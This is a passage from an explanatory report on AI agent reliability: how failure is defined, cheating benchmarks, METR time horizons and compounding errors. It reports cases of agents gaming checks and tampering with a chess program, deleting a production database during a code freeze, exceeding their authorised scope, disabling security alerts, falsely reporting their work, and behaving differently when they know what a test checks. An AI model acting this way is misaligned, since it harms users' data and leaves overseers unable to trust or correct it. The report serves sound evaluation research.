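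Many tests fall between the two. *Hallucination-R1* searches for wordings that cause failures, as an attacker would, but each is one an ordinary person might write. The share of problems a model gets right in every one of 20 wordings is also closer to a worst case than to everyday experience. Such tests help find weaknesses but exaggerate how often ordinary users will encounter them.

A customer whose claim the agent has rejected may also rephrase it and try again, without intending an attack. If the agent wrongly approves 2% of wordings and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries 20 wordings has about a 33% chance of getting a refund that the airline does not owe. The airline could prevent most of these refunds by having its software recognise repeated claims for the same booking and send them to an employee.

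## Expected behaviour as the standard for judging failure

A failure is a departure from what a system should have done, so nobody can count failures without first deciding what that was. For an arithmetic question, the standard is the answer key. For an agent that acts on someone's behalf, there are at least four standards: the user's instruction, the user's evident intention, the deploying company's policy, and the rules published by the model's developer, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These usually agree, but when they conflict, the same action can be a success by one standard and a failure by another.

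### One request, four standards

Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent: "Please cancel booking 4471 and refund my card. I'm driving to the funeral instead, so only my sister will be flying on Friday." The booking covers two seats, one for the customer and one for the sister. The fare conditions allow cash refunds, but the airline has told the agent to offer vouchers and to deny that cash refunds are available. The developer's rules let companies restrict what the agent offers but forbid the agent to deceive customers.

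| Standard | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The instruction, taken literally | Cancel both seats and refund both to the card |
| The customer's evident intention | Cancel only the customer's seat and refund it to the card |
| The airline's policy | Cancel only the customer's seat, offer a voucher and deny that cash is available |
| The developer's published rules | Offer a voucher if the airline wants, but don't deny that cash is available |

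The literal instruction is the easiest standard to check, but following it here would leave the sister without a seat. The customer's intention is closer to what they need, but the agent has to infer it and can get it wrong. The airline's policy has to override the customer's wishes in some cases, such as when a caller wants to skip the identity check, but it is a poor standard when it requires the agent to lie. The developer's rules apply to every company that uses the model, so they are too general to settle most details of a refund.

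One solution is to rank the standards. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the developer's rules above the deploying company's instructions, and those above the user's. An agent following such a ranking would cancel one seat, offer a voucher and, if the customer asked, admit that cash was available, but the airline might still record that conversation as a failure.

The choice of standard can change a failure rate considerably. Suppose the instruction and the intention agree in 90 of 100 requests, and the agent handles 88 of those 90 correctly. In the 10 where they differ, it follows the literal instruction. Its failure rate is 2% if the assessor goes by instructions and 12% if by intentions.

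### When the specification is at fault

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its specification, which describes that function. A service can fail because it doesn't comply with the specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe the function.

For example, the airline might write in its manual that when a customer asks to cancel a booking, the agent should cancel it. Whoever wrote that was probably thinking of people who travel alone. An agent that cancels the sister's seat follows the manual perfectly, but the service has still failed. Training the agent to follow the manual more closely would only make the failure more consistent, so the airline has to rewrite the manual.

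This definition stops a company from excusing every bad result by pointing to its own written rules. But people can disagree afterwards about what they intended, especially once money is at stake.

Automatic tests have the same weakness, because the program that checks the result is also a specification. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. NIST explains that developers must design the training tasks carefully, or the model may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

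### Three explanations for the same action

An agent's unexpected behaviour has three broad explanations: the agent was unable to do the task, the specification was unclear, or the agent pursued something other than what it should have. "Pursued" here means only that its behaviour consistently tends towards some result, such as a passed test, and doesn't imply that the agent has wishes.

The same output often fits all three explanations. Suppose the refund agent has cancelled the sister's seat as well, so the database shows two cancelled seats. The agent may have been unable to work out which passenger was which, or it may have read "booking 4471" as meaning both seats. Or its training may have favoured closing cases quickly, and cancelling a whole booking takes fewer steps than splitting it.

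To tell the explanations apart, an assessor can change one condition at a time and run the task again many times.

| Change | If the agent was unable | If the specification was unclear | If the agent pursued something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task easier | The problem mostly disappears | It continues | It may disappear, because the proper route now works too |
| State the rule explicitly | It continues | It mostly disappears | It may continue, or the agent may find a shortcut that the rule doesn't mention |
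| Make the shortcut useless | It continues | It continues | It mostly disappears |

Several causes of failure can operate at once. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it could not beat. The model tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won normally. Besides being unable to win fairly, it had not been told that tampering was banned, and it could get a recorded win by editing the file that stores the board. Ward concludes that nothing malfunctioned, since the model pursued the objective it had. That is true if the standard is the literal instruction, but most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win by legal moves. Repeating the test with a weaker opponent, and separately with an explicit rule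 against altering the board, would show how much each cause contributed.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran controlled experiments of this sort with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Seeing the cheat also showed them how to do it, but in other experiments Vaid changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". Differences in skill cannot explain the label's effect. An unclear specification explains part of it, because an accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, but it doesn't easily explain why so many agents copied a rejected one.

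The text a model writes while working is another source of evidence. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes break an instruction while citing it in their reasoning, which makes it unlikely that they had lost track of it. It also cites *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models with tempting shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model wrote a rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale could reflect a sincere misreading of the rules, or it could be an excuse.

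Asking the model afterwards does not settle the matter either. When the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models about their attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said a forbidden action was allowed, which the institute thinks may come from genuine misunderstanding.

Even a serious breach can have an innocent explanation. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes a case disclosed by OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent interpreted the instruction as also covering automatic monitoring notices, and disabled security alerts.

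### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

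According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin tried one and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

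The agent may have been unable to predict what its command would do. Empty results could have made it look as if there was no data to lose. The false statement about the rollback fits this explanation, because it suggests that the agent had a poor grasp of Replit's system. An engineer could test this explanation on a copy of the project by asking the agent, in many fresh sessions, what the command does to live data and whether the freeze forbids it. If the answers were usually right, this explanation would be less likely.

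An unclear specification is a much stronger explanation if it refers to the design of the whole service rather than to Lemkin's instruction. Programmers sometimes use "code freeze" for a stop on changes to the program alone, but a ban on any change without permission leaves little doubt that deleting a database is forbidden. Replit's set-up, however, let an agent that was still developing an application write to the live database, so a command that is routine in development could destroy real records.

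The agent may also have been pursuing something else, such as working software. If training had rewarded finished repairs more than pauses to ask for permission, the agent would have seen the empty results as a fault to fix and the freeze as an obstacle. To test this, an engineer could repeat the situation many times under the same freeze, with the apparent fault present in half the runs. If the agent correctly explained both the freeze and the command, yet ran the command mainly when there was something to repair, then more knowledge would not have prevented the deletion. Under this explanation, the statement about the rollback might equally have been an attempt to hide the damage or an ordinary mistake.

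The public evidence consists of one run and the agent's own account of it. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model asked to explain a deletion will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Masad's response supports the view that the service's design was at fault, but the evidence doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the command or disregarded the freeze. Separating the databases helps in either case, because the agent can't delete data in a database it has no access to.

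*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 1,566 as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved normally, so the collection cannot show how often such incidents happen. It does suggest that users complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that game a test.

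### How often agents break the rules

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
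| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

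The figures are imprecise because there were so few repeats. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the better models is uncertain, but the gap between it and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

Two models with the same average cheating rate can also differ in where they cheat. One might cheat every time in a single scenario, while the other cheats occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help buyers tell such models apart.

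Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether every rule was clear. The agent that deleted the shared file might not have noticed that another team needed it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A rate of 62.8% does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on most of a company's tasks, since those may offer fewer opportunities to cheat.

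The AI Security Institute has tested whether AI agents obey explicit limits in a more specialised setting. The agents had to find hidden text in a simulated computer network by exploiting security flaws. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute counted as cheating any shortcut that went outside the task's scope or was explicitly banned by the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for 475 runs of each model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

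If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The tasks also involve breaking into things, which makes permitted and forbidden methods harder to tell apart than in office work. The institute tested older models than those at the top of Gray Swan's list, and the two tests differ too much to show a trend.

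Both measurements depend on recognising cheating when it occurs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Efroni warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses them. This should give dependable counts for the planted shortcuts, but it cannot settle an unclear case such as the sister's seat, where people first have to agree on what the agent should have done.

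### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own standard for acceptable behaviour can override a user's. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects and wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

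One problem was deception, since the model was not always truthful with users about what it had and had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would proceed without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

A customer who only wanted the job done might have preferred this model to the previous one, but OpenAI's standard also covered the model's methods and the honesty of its reports. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain on how hard it is to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". An agent that stopped to ask at every obstacle would rarely exceed its permission but would often leave the work undone.

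GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. This is encouraging, though a cheating test only partly measures whether a model reports its own actions honestly.

### Unreliable or misaligned?

People disagree about whether disobedience and cheating are reliability failures. One view is that they obviously are, because if reliability is the ability to perform as required, an agent that deletes a database during a freeze has failed to do so, whatever the reason. Lemkin lost access to the same records whether the agent misunderstood the command or ignored the instruction. An assessor can count violations without knowing their cause, and a company can set a limit that an agent must stay within before it is allowed to handle refunds.

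Judging failure against expected behaviour also avoids speculation about motives. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues, but still finds the recent incidents worrying.

The other view is that such behaviour is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it, because more skill would not cure it. Better arithmetic prevents wrong totals, but knowing more about testing software might help an agent pass a test by deception. GPT-6.1 Astra completed difficult tasks better than earlier models and was also more deceptive than its predecessor. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* attributes failures as different as disabling a test and deleting a user's files to a single property: training selected the agent's behaviour because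 it scored well with graders, and the user's objective is only a stand-in for scoring well.

If many violations share a cause, a small one is a warning about larger ones. Cheating can spread in a way that a fault in an arithmetic routine normally would not. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. Vaid also found that cheating carried over to a new problem, where agents had no teammates' work to copy. The rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

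The misalignment view depends on diagnosing why an agent failed, and the evidence for a diagnosis is often poor. Some of the cheating that the AI Security Institute counted may have been misunderstanding, which clearer rules could prevent. The reliability view relies on counting violations, but a count predicts future violations only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

OpenAI has tested that assumption. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol passed a safety test 92% of the time when researchers told it the test checked respect for warnings, but only 18% of the time when they told it the same test checked resistance to prompt injection, which means hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. All six models in the study looked less safe in tests than they were in real work. These tests understated the models' safety, but a model that behaved better in tests than at work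 would make the count falsely reassuring.

The two views are compatible if "unreliable" describes the result and "misaligned" describes a cause. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, treats reliability and loss of control as separate problems, but a single incident can involve both. The airline can use the count alone to decide whether to switch the refund agent off, but it needs the diagnosis to repair the agent, because clearer instructions won't help if the agent already interprets them correctly.

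Assessors can make the count more trustworthy by testing agents on material that closely resembles real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that simulates a new model's deployment using real conversations with identifying details removed. An airline could do something similar by testing its new agent on last month's refund requests, using a copy of the booking database so that mistakes don't affect passengers' bookings.

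## How small error rates add up over long tasks

The standard definition of reliability specifies a time interval because a system that runs longer has more chances to fail. If each of n steps in a task independently succeeds with probability p and any failed step ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The same formula gives the probability of handling n requests without a failure.

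| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Steps are awkward to count because one agent might write a program in a single action while another might edit it thirty times. Researchers therefore often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

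### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each length:

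S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon and gets an 80% horizon from the same curve.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the work would take a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 workers could each do one.

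### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results roughly fit a simpler curve. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. Ord's model assumes that an agent's hazard is the same in every minute of human working time. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length T, a task of length 2T amounts to two of those in a row, so its chance is 25%. In general,

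S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

and T is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay.

If an agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), where T is the length it completes half the time, then the length it completes with probability p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). This is 0.322T for 80%, 0.152T for 90% and 0.0145T for 99%. An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. It would reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

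Under the model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because a 50% chance of getting through one day means a 25% chance of getting through two. The model also has only one adjustable number, while METR's curve has two. Ord judged that the two curves fitted the data about equally well, but didn't test this formally.

### Figures for 2026 models

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. The third column of the next table shows each 50% horizon multiplied by Ord's factor of 0.322.

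| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | 80% horizon in METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 110 min | 54 min (24–109 min) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 124 min | 90 min (52–159 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 232 min | 70 min (27–170 min) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 5.6 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) |

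Every 80% horizon in METR's data is shorter than the half-life model predicts. The intervals are too wide for any single row to be strong evidence, and all four models attempted the same tasks, so a quirk of those tasks could affect every row. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), reported the same pattern in older models. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times shorter.

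Long horizons are especially uncertain because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times are guesses more often for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but change their doubling time by less than 10%.

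Cheating can make the measurement nearly meaningless. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in METR's new task set are estimates.

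Agents do worse on the work that companies give them. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate 80% horizons in real work, meaning the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives these estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam compares them with horizons 33 and 41 times longer, but those are extrapolations from METR's chart rather than METR measurements, so the size of the gap is doubtful.

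The two OpenAI figures fit the half-life model badly. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, the model implies an 80% horizon of roughly 35 to 70 minutes, well above Naam's 16 minutes. Real work probably mixes tasks agents nearly always complete with short tasks they nearly always fail.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

A lower 80% horizon than predicted suggests that the hazard is highest early in a task and falls later. Several researchers drew that conclusion in 2026 after fitting a Weibull curve,

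S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. A shape κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a value below 1 means a falling one. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Hamilton that found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this kind of evidence and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

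Ord's first paper had already shown a different pattern for people, whose success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, compared with the 0.4% that a constant hazard would predict at 12 hours. (Ord's text says 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data may mix people of different abilities.

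The same objection applies to agents, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. During each hour, an agent fails in 50% of the remaining runs on hard tasks and 10% of those on easy tasks. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Its overall failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 13% in the fifth, although the rate never changes within any task.

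METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ruiqi Zhao proves that if a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is consistent with a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task. All four models in the table meet that condition.

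Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard, or the risk of failure at each moment, stays constant during a task. If it does, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the chance that both short runs succeed is higher than the chance that the long one does, the second hour must be riskier than the first. In METR's newer data, Ruiqi Zhao found this sign of a rising hazard for nine of the ten models with time horizons of at least 100 minutes. With only the tasks that people had been timed on, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten.

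This comparison assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a separate one-hour task. To test this, Ruiqi Zhao gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a chain of arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous result by one listed number and adding another. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to step 48, it got all of the first 24 right in only 573 of 800. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to step 96.

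Most of Qwen's decline seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Failures also accumulated faster in the second half of the chain than in the first. The experiment used small models doing artificial arithmetic, so agents doing office work may behave differently. But it shows that a longer task can be harder from the start, and METR's data can't be used to separate this effect from errors that build up along the way.

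The half-life model is a rough guide to how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it is a poor basis for predicting very high reliability. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it implies a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through that version's 50% and 80% horizons, implies about three and a half minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

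*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### Clustered errors, repairs and irreversible steps

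The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake often causes several others. An agent that misreads a customer's travel date may choose the wrong fare rule, calculate the wrong refund and write the wrong explanation. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes an error-free run more likely. If 1% of steps are wrong but the errors come in groups of five, a new group starts at 0.2% of steps, and the agent completes 100 steps without an error about 82% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would do so about 37% of the time.

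Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its errors in time, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

The evidence on how well agents recover from their mistakes is mixed. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. A programming agent can run its code and see an error message, but a refund agent that misreads a policy may get no such signal. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the tasks that leading systems find surprisingly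 hard.

Some errors can't be undone. Suppose 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as sending a payment or an email, and the agent can fix 90% of its errors on the other 90 steps but none on these ten. Its chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰, or about 83%. The ten irreversible steps cause more than half of the remaining failures, so a company with limited staff should put its human checks there. It can also make some steps reversible, for example by holding refunds for an hour before paying them. Replit's backups made it possible to recover Jason Lemkin's database.

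### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers often protect against failures by having several components do the same job. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If three agents each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If all three fail on the same cases, the error rate stays at 10%, and the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy.

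Majority voting can fail to improve accuracy even when agents don't copy one another or share any fault. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and every agent gets them right, while each agent has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 20. Each agent is right 90% of the time overall. The majority is also right half the time on the hard requests, so voting gives 90% too.

Running several copies of one model gives little protection against errors, because the copies tend to fail on the same tasks. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that grouped repeated runs by one model on the same task. In 83% of these groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

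Different models may share fewer errors, but they clearly share some. Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested got the question about the pen and the coffee wrong, and METR's method relies on long tasks being harder for nearly all models. To estimate the chance that two particular models will fail on the same refund request, which these findings don't give, a company can run both on its past requests and count how often both are wrong. If each model is wrong on 10% of requests and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on close to 10%, the second model is almost useless as a check.

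When agents work together, an error can also spread from one to the next. If five agents handle a claim in turn and each introduces an uncorrected error 2% of the time, about 10% of claims end up wrong. Sharing information can also make agents fail together, even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose ten refund agents each misread the policy 2% of the time. If they read it separately, usually at most one is wrong. If they all rely on one agent's summary, there is a 2% chance that all ten are wrong, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

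Bad behaviour, like wrong facts, can spread between agents, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. A vote among agents that can read each other's work may therefore be much less informative than a vote among agents that answer separately.

A checker works best when it uses different evidence from the agent it checks. A second agent that reads the same outdated policy page will approve the same wrong refund, while a program that compares the amount with the fare database may catch it. Checking partway through a long task can also limit the damage. When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to about that of a short chain. This may have worked because the lists were shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in its context. Either way, someone has to verify the intermediate result, which is easy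 for a sum and much harder for a half-finished legal document.

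## Whether more capable models are more reliable

On one view, developers only need to raise accuracy, and nobody needs to study reliability separately. An agent that gets every task right does so on every run and however the task is worded, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence. A company with an unreliable agent could then wait for a better one.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect system. They compare it with fairness, where a perfectly accurate classifier must also be fair because extra mistakes about one group would bring its accuracy below 100%. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and benchmark builders write harder tests as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. Agents A and B in the earlier example both solved 60% of their tasks, but only A always failed the same ones.

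This reply shows that accuracy and reliability can diverge. Whether they do in practice has to be measured, and the results have changed as models have improved.

### A warning from 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that newer models got more questions right than earlier ones but avoided fewer questions, so more of their failures were plausible wrong answers. The newer models still failed on some questions that people find easy.

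To establish which questions were easy, the researchers asked people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes the test, which covers simple arithmetic, scrambled words, geography, science and rearranging information. The participants were 189 residents of the US and the UK, aged 19 to 78, and each question came in 27 wordings. (The test is called ReliabilityBench, like the unrelated 2026 benchmark for agents.)

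Larger models can decline questions instead of answering everything. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the factual questions it would otherwise have got wrong. How readily a model declines seems to depend on how its developer trains it as well as its size. Failures on easy questions have lasted longer than the tendency to answer everything, and a test from November 2026, described below, measures them in the newest models.

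### How the Princeton study works

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA can require web browsing, running code and reading files. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept the remaining 26.

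Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero for models that have that setting. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- Software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, through timeouts, server errors and similar faults.
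- Tools and data changed format, so that a flight's departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model also checked the record of each run for broken rules.

From these runs the researchers calculated twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time, money and other resources |
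| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail, when formats change, and when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of a task's runs that succeed. The task's score is

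(2p − 1)².

If the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, the score is 1. With four successes, p is 0.8, so the score is 0.6² = 0.36, and with three it is 0.2² = 0.04. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. An agent whose result on every run was a coin toss would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all come out the same. More runs would bring the score closer to the agent's underlying consistency.

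The researchers calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and report safety separately. Consistency is the average of outcomes, actions and resources, with the two metrics for actions counted as one. Robustness is the average of its metrics, while predictability uses the Brier score alone. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness on GAIA, for an overall reliability of 0.79.

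Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, while the agent's ratings of its own confidence make up a third. Suppose an agent either succeeded on all five runs of a task or failed on all five, and an update made it succeed on exactly three of the five runs of every task. Its outcome consistency would drop from 1 to 0.04, but this would lower its overall reliability by only about 0.11. The change would probably seem much bigger to a customer whose refund depended on which run they got.

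### Results by dimension

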